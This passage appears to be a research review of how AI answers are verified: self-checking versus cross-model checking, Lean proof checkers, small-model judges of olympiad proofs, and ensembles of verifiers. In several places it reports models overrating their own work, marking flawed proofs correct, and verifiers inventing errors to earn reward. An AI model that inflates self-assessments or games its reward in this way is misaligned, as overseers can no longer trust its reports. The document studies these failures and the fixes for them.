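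The generator's accuracy, as well as shared mistakes, could explain why self-checking helps less than checking another model's answers. A model that is right 90 percent of the time can add at most 10 points to its own accuracy by checking itself, but it can add far more to the accuracy of a weak model from another family. When a self-checking model improves, it also becomes a stronger generator, and Zhou and colleagues found that a stronger generator's remaining errors are harder for any verifier to catch.

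For a more direct test, Lu and colleagues measured how similar the solutions of 12 models were by converting them into numerical vectors and comparing each pair of models. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers from generators whose solutions resembled their own, and the gain from checking across families fell as the resemblance grew. Within families, the gains were too small to show a clear trend. The results across families were the same when the researchers measured similarity by the probability that the verifier assigns to the generator's text, minus the average that all verifiers assign to it. Subtracting the average largely removes differences between generators, but not differences in the verifiers' ability.

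The family labels are also imperfect. All the models in the "DeepSeek" family are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further, so some pairs counted as unrelated are both derived from Qwen. This probably makes the benefit of a truly unrelated verifier look smaller than it is.

Reasoning models may gain little from self-checking because they already check their work while solving, so a separate check by the same model would mostly repeat it. Lu and colleagues searched solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "that's wrong", and found them in 96 percent of Qwen3's outputs and 73 percent of the DeepSeek family's, but in only 1 to 2 percent of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The explanation is plausible, but the search is crude because it also counts the word "wait", which doesn't prove that a real check followed. The researchers also didn't test how reasoning models perform when they don't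 check themselves while solving.

A verifier may still be biased towards its own work even when it has a reference solution. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) gave three models reference solutions and a marking scheme, and had them grade 435 competition proofs that the same three models had written. The table shows how far the models' grades were, on average, above or below those of human experts on a scale from 0 to 7.

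| Grader | Proofs by o3 | Proofs by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Proofs by DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | −0.37 | +0.31 | −0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.09 | +1.42 | +0.45 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +0.23 | +0.96 | +0.99 |

Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 overrated their own proofs most, while o3 underrated its own. All three overrated Gemini's proofs, so Gemini overrated its own partly because they look better than they are. But each model's scores were also furthest from the experts' scores on its own proofs. This was true even of o3, whose average error was 1.12 points on its own proofs, compared with 0.78 on Gemini's.

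### Changing only the verifier

In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) kept the candidates, the prompt and the selection rule fixed and changed only the verifier. Three small open models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, each wrote four answers per question. If all four agreed, the system returned that answer without a check. Otherwise, the verifier read one solution for each distinct answer, without seeing the vote counts. For each solution, it had to quote the facts used, test whether the conditions for the method were met and give a verdict. The system returned the accepted answer with the most votes, or the majority answer if the verifier accepted none.

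The questions came from GSM8K, MATH-500 and JEEBench, which is based on an Indian engineering entrance exam. About half were altered versions, many designed so that the obvious method gives a wrong answer. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with majority vote, in percentage points, and the tokens used in addition to those for the four answers.

| Verifier | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench | Extra tokens |
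|---|---|---|---|---|
| The generator itself | −3.3 | −2.3 | −2.2 | 33–64% |
| gpt-oss-120b | +5.0 | +5.9 | +3.5 | 44–100% |
| gpt-oss-120b, reasoning freely | +5.6 | +9.6 | +12.7 | 21–69% |
| Perfect selection | +6.1 | +12.4 | +17.9 | – |

The loss on JEEBench could be due to chance, but the other differences from majority vote are clear. The third row is a control in which gpt-oss-120b reasoned in its own way instead of following the required steps. The control used less compute and was more accurate, so the gain did not come from those steps.

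In one failed self-check, the question had been altered to say that Sara earns $4 for each time she mows the lawn after the first four. The generator, acting as verifier, quoted this condition word for word and then accepted a solution that paid her for every mowing. In 83 percent of a small sample of 41 such checks, the generator discussed the altered condition but still approved the solution that misused it.

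### How strong must a verdict be to overrule a vote?

The votes are already evidence of which answer is right, so a verifier's verdict must be strong enough to outweigh them. On the GSM8K questions that Agrawal and colleagues used for development, an answer with three of the four votes was right 77.8 percent of the time, and an answer with one vote was right 9.7 percent of the time. The odds of being right are about 3.5 and 0.11, and their ratio is 32.4 when calculated from unrounded figures. The verifier's acceptance of the single-vote answer must have a likelihood ratio above 32.4 to make that answer the more likely one to be right.

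When the generators checked their own answers on GSM8K, they accepted 57.0 percent of the correct candidates and 36.5 percent of the wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. Acceptance by the generator therefore raises the single-vote answer's chance of being right from 9.7 percent to about 14 percent. Even if the generator also rejects the majority answer, the combined ratio is at most 2.3. With gpt-oss-120b as the verifier, the ratio for acceptance alone was 47.5, which raises the single-vote answer's chance to about 84 percent.

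Other splits need less evidence. When one answer has two votes and two others have one each, the ratio must exceed 9.7 to justify choosing a single-vote answer, and in a two–two tie any ratio above 1 helps. A self-check could therefore still help break ties. The losses in the table come from letting weak verdicts overrule any vote.

The exact threshold is less certain than the contrast between the verifiers. When Agrawal and colleagues re-estimated it from all the GSM8K data, the threshold for a three–one split rose to 51.9, slightly above what gpt-oss-120b provides. Yet gpt-oss-120b changed 14 such votes, correcting ten answers and making two wrong. The other 52 of its 66 changes were on weaker splits, where the thresholds were much lower.

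The experiment doesn't show whether the verifier has to be stronger than the generators or just different from them. The verifier, gpt-oss-120b, is roughly 10 to 30 times larger than the generators, comes from another developer and, unlike them, was trained to reason. Any of these differences could explain the result. A test could separate strength from model family by comparing verifiers with equal solving accuracy, some from the generator's family and some from other families.

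Agrawal and colleagues also did not test gpt-oss-120b by itself on the original questions. Selection can't beat coverage, which was 41.8 percent on JEEBench, so if gpt-oss-120b can solve more than that, using it to answer the questions directly would be better than using it to select. Its solutions were used to help approve the altered questions, which may have favoured it. However, its gains on the unaltered questions were similar, at 3.8, 6.7 and 2.8 points.

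The cost figures weight verifier tokens the same as tokens from a much smaller generator. Skipping the verifier when all four answers agreed saved a lot on GSM8K, where this happened on 74 percent of questions. On JEEBench, the answers agreed on only 10 percent of questions, and almost half of those unanimous answers were wrong. The verifier call also raised the waiting time on JEEBench from 31 to 92 seconds. Majority vote with eight answers was not tested, but the fourth answer had added at most 1.4 points, so four more would probably not have matched the gains from gpt-oss-120b.

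### Self-checking with many verdicts

The best evidence for self-checking without special training comes from a study that used much more compute. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, write 200 answers per question and judge each one up to 50 times. Before each verdict, the model rewrote the answer as a theorem with lemmas and proofs. If the top answers had similar scores but disagreed, the model compared each pair 100 times.

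| Method | AIME 2024 (15 questions) | MATH (500) | LiveBench Math (200) | LiveBench Reasoning (140) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | 426 | 104 | 63 |
| Majority of 200 | 4 | 460 | 118 | 75 |
| Majority of 1,000 | 3 | 460 | 120 | 73 |
| Self-checking 200 | 8 | 467 | 135 | 97 |

Each figure comes from a single run, and the AIME set is tiny, but the gain on the reasoning questions is large. Voting over more answers would not have produced this gain, since 1,000 answers did no better than 200. On MATH, the comparisons were essential, because self-checking without them solved 457 questions, fewer than majority vote.

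Checking each answer many times helps when a model's errors as a verifier are inconsistent. Suppose it accepts a correct answer 60 percent of the time and a wrong one 40 percent of the time. A single verdict is weak evidence, but with 50 independent verdicts on each, the correct answer gets the higher score about 98 percent of the time. On one AIME question, 124 of the 200 answers were "1" and one was the correct "601". The correct answer scored 0.98, while the "1" answers scored at most 0.36. The model usually made the same mistake when solving the question but could often detect it when checking.

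Accuracy also rose with the number of candidates on questions where at least one candidate was correct. Although one would expect a larger pool to contain more convincing wrong answers, Zhao and colleagues suggest that it is also more likely to contain a correct answer with clear and complete reasoning, which is easier to verify.

At the prices of the time, the full procedure cost about $650 per question, or $200 if a quick first round removed weak candidates. Using the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash as the verifier cut the cost to $12 and still beat majority vote on three of the four sets, though by only one question on LiveBench Math.

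### Training a model to check itself

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a model trained to write proofs often marked its own proofs correct even when a separate verifier could easily find flaws. They removed this tendency by training the model in stages.

They first trained a verifier on proofs that mathematicians had scored 0, 0.5 or 1. It earned a reward for matching the human score, but it could do that while inventing errors. They therefore trained another model to check whether the reported errors were real and justified the score, and made the verifier's reward depend on this too. Finally, they trained a generator to write a proof followed by an assessment of it. The reward for a properly formatted response was

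$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m,$$

where $s$ is the separate verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the score the generator gives itself, and $m$ is the quality of its assessment, from 0 to 1. With a well-argued assessment, a correct proof that the generator also scores as correct earns 1. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the generator admits that it is worthless and nothing if it claims that the proof is correct.

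In the final system, one model wrote, checked and revised the proofs, and the search stopped early only if a proof passed all 64 of the model's checks. According to human experts, it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. A model can therefore learn to check its own work well enough to solve very hard problems. However, the training relied on human scores and a separate verifier, and Shao and colleagues didn't compare the result with checks by an unrelated model.

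A model can also learn to check its answers from a copy of itself that has seen the reference solutions. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, had Qwen3-8B criticise and revise its own answers for up to 20 rounds. Without training, the model gave its answers higher and higher scores while their accuracy stagnated. They then gave one copy of the model the reference solution and trained another copy to reproduce the first copy's feedback without seeing the solution. On science questions that the model had never solved in its initial attempts, accuracy was 1.5 percent without checking, 2.1 percent with untrained self-checking and 21.0 percent with the trained verifier. Better checking may not account for the whole gain, because the reference solutions may also have taught the verifier some science.

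Even closely related verifiers can complement each other if they are trained differently. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) built a system from three versions of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. One was the released model, one was trained further on example proofs and verdicts, and one was trained further by reinforcement learning on its own proofs. They tested these versions as verifiers on 300 proofs, accepting a proof only if each version used approved it eight times out of eight. A jury of three outside models (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) decided which proofs were correct.

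The version trained on examples accepted eight wrong proofs, or 4.5 percent of them. Requiring the reinforcement-learning version to accept a proof as well eliminated six of the eight and cut the rate to 1.1 percent, while requiring the released model instead eliminated only two. Adding the reinforcement-learning version also reduced the share of correct proofs accepted from 31 to 19 percent, but the likelihood ratio rose from about 7 to 17. The versions still shared mistakes. The reinforcement-learning version accepted 12 percent of all wrong proofs but two of those eight (25 percent), and the released model accepted 32 percent of all wrong proofs but six of the eight (75 percent). One proof with a false conclusion passed all 24 checks by the three versions, but the outside jury gave it zero points.

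Outside models can make the same errors as a system's own verifiers. The system scored 30 of 42 points at the 2026 IMO, one above the gold-medal threshold, but its own verifiers and the jury of outside models both estimated about 32. The whole difference came from two problems on which the official graders gave one point each. The shared error was small, since the verifiers and the jury both gave the two proofs a combined score of only about 4 out of 14.

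## What lets a less capable verifier succeed?

Shared mistakes do little harm when checking an answer takes no judgement. Someone who knows no shortcut can factor 8,051 by dividing it by each prime in turn, which works at the 23rd attempt, with 83. Checking that 83 and 97 are the factors takes only one multiplication. The difference grows quickly with the size of the number. For the product of two 20-digit primes, multiplying the factors by hand takes about 400 single-digit multiplications, while finding them by trying each prime in turn could take two billion billion divisions. Even the better factoring methods publicly known for ordinary computers slow down much faster than multiplication as the numbers grow.

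A finished Sudoku grid is just as easy to check. The verifier looks for repeated digits in nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes, then compares the grid with the printed clues. Without that comparison, any valid grid would pass as the solution to any puzzle.

Computer scientists call such an answer a certificate, a short piece of information that lets a simple procedure settle the question. Someone who could never factor a 40-digit number can check the factors by multiplying them on paper. So where a certificate exists, a verifier only has to carry out the test correctly, even if it solves questions less accurately than the generator or can't solve this one at all.

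Many questions have no known short certificate. A finished grid proves that a Sudoku has a solution, but not that it has only one. To check uniqueness, the verifier generally has to search for a second solution, which can be as hard as solving the puzzle. Retrieved evidence for fact checking and unit tests for code are partial substitutes for a certificate. They make checking easier, but wrong answers can still pass.

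Nobody has proved that finding an answer is harder than checking one in general. The open question, known as P versus NP, is whether some problems have answers that are easy to check but hard to find. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson puts the chance that such problems exist at 96 percent.

### Proof checkers

Every proof in Lean has to pass a small program called the kernel (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*). The kernel checks proofs but doesn't search for them, so its solving accuracy is zero.

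In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day, both with versions that Lean could check. This conjecture, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, had been open since the late 1970s. It states that there is no fast way to compute the permanent of a square table of numbers. There is a fast way to compute the determinant, whose formula is identical except that some terms have minus signs. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the Lean versions certify the result well beyond the usual standard for a journal paper.

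This clearly refutes the claim that a verifier must be able to solve what it checks, but the proof must spell out every step. Anthropic's paper has 70 pages and its Lean proof has 73,000 lines, more than 1,000 lines per page, according to *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). OpenAI's Lean proof has 440,000 lines.

Running the checker takes far less time. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that one of the newer kernels checks all 2.5 million lines of Lean's main mathematics library in about 100 seconds on eight threads. At that rate, 73,000 lines would take about three seconds. The AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which has 17.4 million lines (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*), would take about 12 minutes. Memory can be a tighter limit than time, and de Moura warns that the current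 way of running additional kernels doesn't scale to the largest projects.

The kernel must be correct. AI models found several bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, and Lean now ships with four additional kernels, so that a false proof would have to get past several programs. Under Breitner's supervision, Claude wrote one of these kernels and proved that it never accepts a contradiction, assuming that ordinary set theory is consistent. Mathematicians used this kernel to check the Riemann proof.

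### Proving the right statement

A proof checker establishes that a formal statement is true, but not that it is the statement its author intended. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, worries more about such a mismatch than about bugs in Lean.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, gives an example of a misstated theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean uses its natural numbers, which include zero. The resulting statement is false, because $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, but Lean accepts it as well-formed. This error does little damage, since nobody can prove a false statement. An extra assumption that no numbers can satisfy would be worse, because it would make the statement trivially true and Lean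 would accept a very short proof of it.

A Lean expert can spot the zero at a glance, but a formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem about symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. The Lean code may also cover less than the paper it accompanies. In October 2026, OpenAI released 290 mathematical results with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who hears only that a paper "comes with Lean" could easily assume so.

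Someone therefore has to compare the formal and printed versions, which again takes judgement. Anthropic used AI models for this comparison in its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long some logic problems must take to solve. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) points out that other instances of the models that wrote the Lean proof also reviewed it. The risk of shared mistakes returns, but it now concerns a statement and its definitions instead of thousands of steps.

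A theorem can also be right when the written argument for it is wrong. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked a version of GPT-6 to turn a faulty argument about the polynomial $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ into a Lean proof. The argument factored it as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which is −1 at $x = 0$, where the polynomial is 1. The model used the correct factors without noting the change, and Lean accepted the proof. That is fine if the aim is to establish the theorem, but if the candidate is the written argument, the verifier has accepted a wrong one.

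Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One estimate in the paper assumes control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the corresponding Lean result assumes five. They say the Lean code doesn't check the paper's estimate, but they don't claim that the estimate is wrong.

Translation can also lead a verifier to reject correct proofs. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' written proofs into Lean. Of 56 proofs that experts judged fully correct, the system accepted 41 (73 percent), marked 11 as containing an error and marked 4 as incomplete.

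Formal proof also works outside mathematics if someone can state precisely what a program must do. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Unlike unit tests, a proof can cover every possible input, but such proofs used to take experts years to write. A capable generator can write them, which makes the proof checker, a very strict but unintelligent verifier, much more useful.

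### Small models as judges of olympiad proofs

A proof in ordinary prose has no such mechanical test, so a verifier has to judge it. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, tested how capable a model must be to judge such proofs. Two commercial models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and four smaller open models judged AI-written proofs for olympiad-level problems. They had no reference solutions or marking schemes. Human experts had graded the same proofs.

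Balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6 percent for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The choice of prompt could matter more than the choice of model. A strict step-by-step prompt that made models reject many correct proofs lowered GPT-5.2's score by 27.3 points. The open models were also less consistent, giving the same verdict in all three judgments of a proof up to about 25 percentage points less often.

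The open models' main weakness was leniency. On average, they accepted flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often than the commercial models, while the two groups' rates of rejecting correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points. (Naik and colleagues call an accepted flawed proof a false negative. Papers that count a correct proof as the positive case call it a false positive.) Sometimes gpt-oss-120b repeated a faulty step and declared it valid. At other times it missed a gap in the proof because it had filled the gap with its own argument.

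To find out whether the models lacked the ability to catch these errors or just weren't using it, the researchers had Claude Code, a programming agent, write and refine prompts for gpt-oss-120b. The test set had 140 flawed proofs, whose errors GPT-5 Mini had described with the help of reference solutions. With twelve prompts together, gpt-oss-120b found the right error in 137 of the 140 proofs. With the strictest prompt alone, it found 108. One of the more inventive prompts made use of the model's bad habit of repairing proofs by asking it to repair the proof, then reject it if it had needed repairs.

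Some of these prompts wrongly rejected up to 37.3 percent of correct proofs on their own, so a system that rejected a proof whenever any of them raised an objection would reject far too many correct ones. Naik and colleagues therefore ran another search for a set of prompts that did well on both correct and incorrect proofs. The best set has eight prompts and takes twelve calls. A general grading prompt is run five times, and seven specialised prompts are run once each to check for problems such as a misused theorem or a step that doesn't follow. The system accepts a proof if at least eight of the twelve verdicts are favourable.

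On ProofBench, one of the three sets of proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5 to 85.2 percent, higher than GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3.1 Pro scored there without the extra prompts. The share of proofs on which it gave the same verdict three times rose from 76.8 to 92.0 percent. If the model were equally accurate on correct and flawed proofs, its likelihood ratio would have risen from about 3.1 to 5.8. Unlike repeated runs of one prompt, different prompts can lead a model to different mistakes. Two of the original twelve prompts produced different verdicts on 51 percent of the problems.

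This is good evidence against the claim that a verifier has to be as good at mathematics as the leading models. But the experiment didn't record which problems each verifier could solve, so it doesn't show that a model can judge proofs of problems it can't solve. The small models also relied on prompts that two stronger models helped to develop. The search for prompts used 200 human-graded proofs, and then 400 more examples to choose the final set. This work is done only once, but the twelve calls are repeated for every candidate, so best-of-16 takes 192 calls.

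Olympiad problems may also be a favourable case, because many have well-known types of solution and graders broadly agree on how much detail a proof needs. The university-level proofs that Kong and colleagues selected would be a harder test of the twelve calls, as gpt-oss-120b accepted most of the invalid ones.

### Combining many unreliable verifiers

Saad-Falcon and colleagues improved verification by combining models instead of prompts. Their system, Weaver, uses 33 open verifiers with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Some are scoring models, and others are language models prompted as judges. A plain average weights a poor verifier as heavily as a good one. Learning better weights normally requires many answers that people have marked right or wrong, but Weaver estimates them mostly from how often the verifiers agree.

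Suppose half of all candidates are correct, and three verifiers, A, B and C, each accept half of the candidates. If their verdicts were unrelated, any two verifiers would both accept 25 percent of the candidates. Instead, A and B both accept 33 percent, A and C 29 percent, and B and C 27 percent. A agrees with B and C more than they agree with each other, which suggests that A is the most accurate.

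Two equations make this exact. Let $p$ be the share of candidates that are correct, and let verifier $i$ have correct acceptance rate $a_i$ and false acceptance rate $f_i$. If the verifiers' errors are independent, then

$$\Pr(i \text{ accepts}) = p\,a_i + (1-p)\,f_i,$$

$$\Pr(i \text{ and } j \text{ both accept}) = p\,a_i a_j + (1-p)\,f_i f_j.$$

Counting the left-hand sides doesn't require knowing which candidates are correct. In the example, solving the equations shows that A accepts 90 percent of correct candidates and 10 percent of wrong ones, B accepts 70 and 30 percent, and C accepts 60 and 40 percent. With 33 verifiers there are 528 pairs, and Weaver searches for the rates that best fit all of them.

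It then weighs each verdict by these rates. Suppose A accepts a candidate that B and C reject. A's acceptance multiplies the odds that the candidate is correct by 9, B's rejection by 0.3/0.7 and C's by 0.4/0.6. The odds rise from 1 to about 2.6, or a 72 percent chance, although a majority of the verifiers rejected the candidate.

The equations have a second solution in which every verifier is worse than chance and A is the worst. Weaver rules this out by assuming that most verifiers are better than chance, and it discards the least informative ones beforehand. The independence assumption is harder to satisfy. If B and C came from the same model family and made the same mistakes, their frequent agreement would make both look more reliable than they are.

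Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested the system on 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B. The averages cover MATH500, GPQA Diamond and two sets of general-knowledge questions:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Plain average of ten leading scoring models | 69.1% |
| Majority vote | 72.2% |
| Highest-ranked single scoring model | 72.7% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Coverage | 91.9% |

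OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, scored 86.7 percent with a single answer per question. In a smaller version of the experiment, Llama 3.1 8B wrote the answers and the verifiers had at most about 8 billion parameters. Weaver raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 57.2 percent with majority vote to 70.0 percent, close to the 71.6 percent that the 70-billion-parameter model reached with majority vote.

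Weaver uses a few labeled answers to estimate $p$ and to decide what score counts as an acceptance. Its average was 84.5 percent with labels for 1 percent of the data, 87.5 percent with labels for 5 percent, and 79.0 percent with a fixed threshold. The main result therefore seems to depend on more than the handful of labels that the paper's description suggests, though still on far fewer than ordinary training would need.

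The largest verifiers were about the same size as the generator, so this experiment provides little evidence about whether small verifiers can check a much stronger model. It shows that no single verifier has to be good enough by itself, but this takes up to 3,300 verdicts per question.

### Moving the capability into training

Saad-Falcon and colleagues then trained a much smaller network, with about 400 million parameters, to predict Weaver's combined score from a question and an answer. On GPQA Diamond, it kept 98.2 percent of Weaver's accuracy. Total computation per question fell 97 percent, from 35.35 to 1.01 exaFLOPs (billion billion arithmetic operations). The paper also reports a 99.97 percent reduction, which probably refers to checking alone, since writing the 100 answers accounts for nearly all of the remaining 1.01 exaFLOPs.

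The small network outputs only a score and can't answer questions itself, yet it chose well among answers from a model about 175 times its size. This is strong evidence that a verifier doesn't need to solve problems as accurately as the generator does. However, the network learned from larger verifiers' scores on 80 percent of the benchmark data and was tested on the rest. It may work less well on another subject, or on answers from a newer generator that makes different mistakes. Retraining it would mean running the large verifiers again.

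Training can also improve generative verifiers. In *Generative Verifiers* (2024), Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues proposed training a language model to give its verdict as ordinary text, instead of adding a separate output for a score. Singhi and colleagues trained verifiers this way, and needed GPT-4o to write the training examples but not to check new answers.
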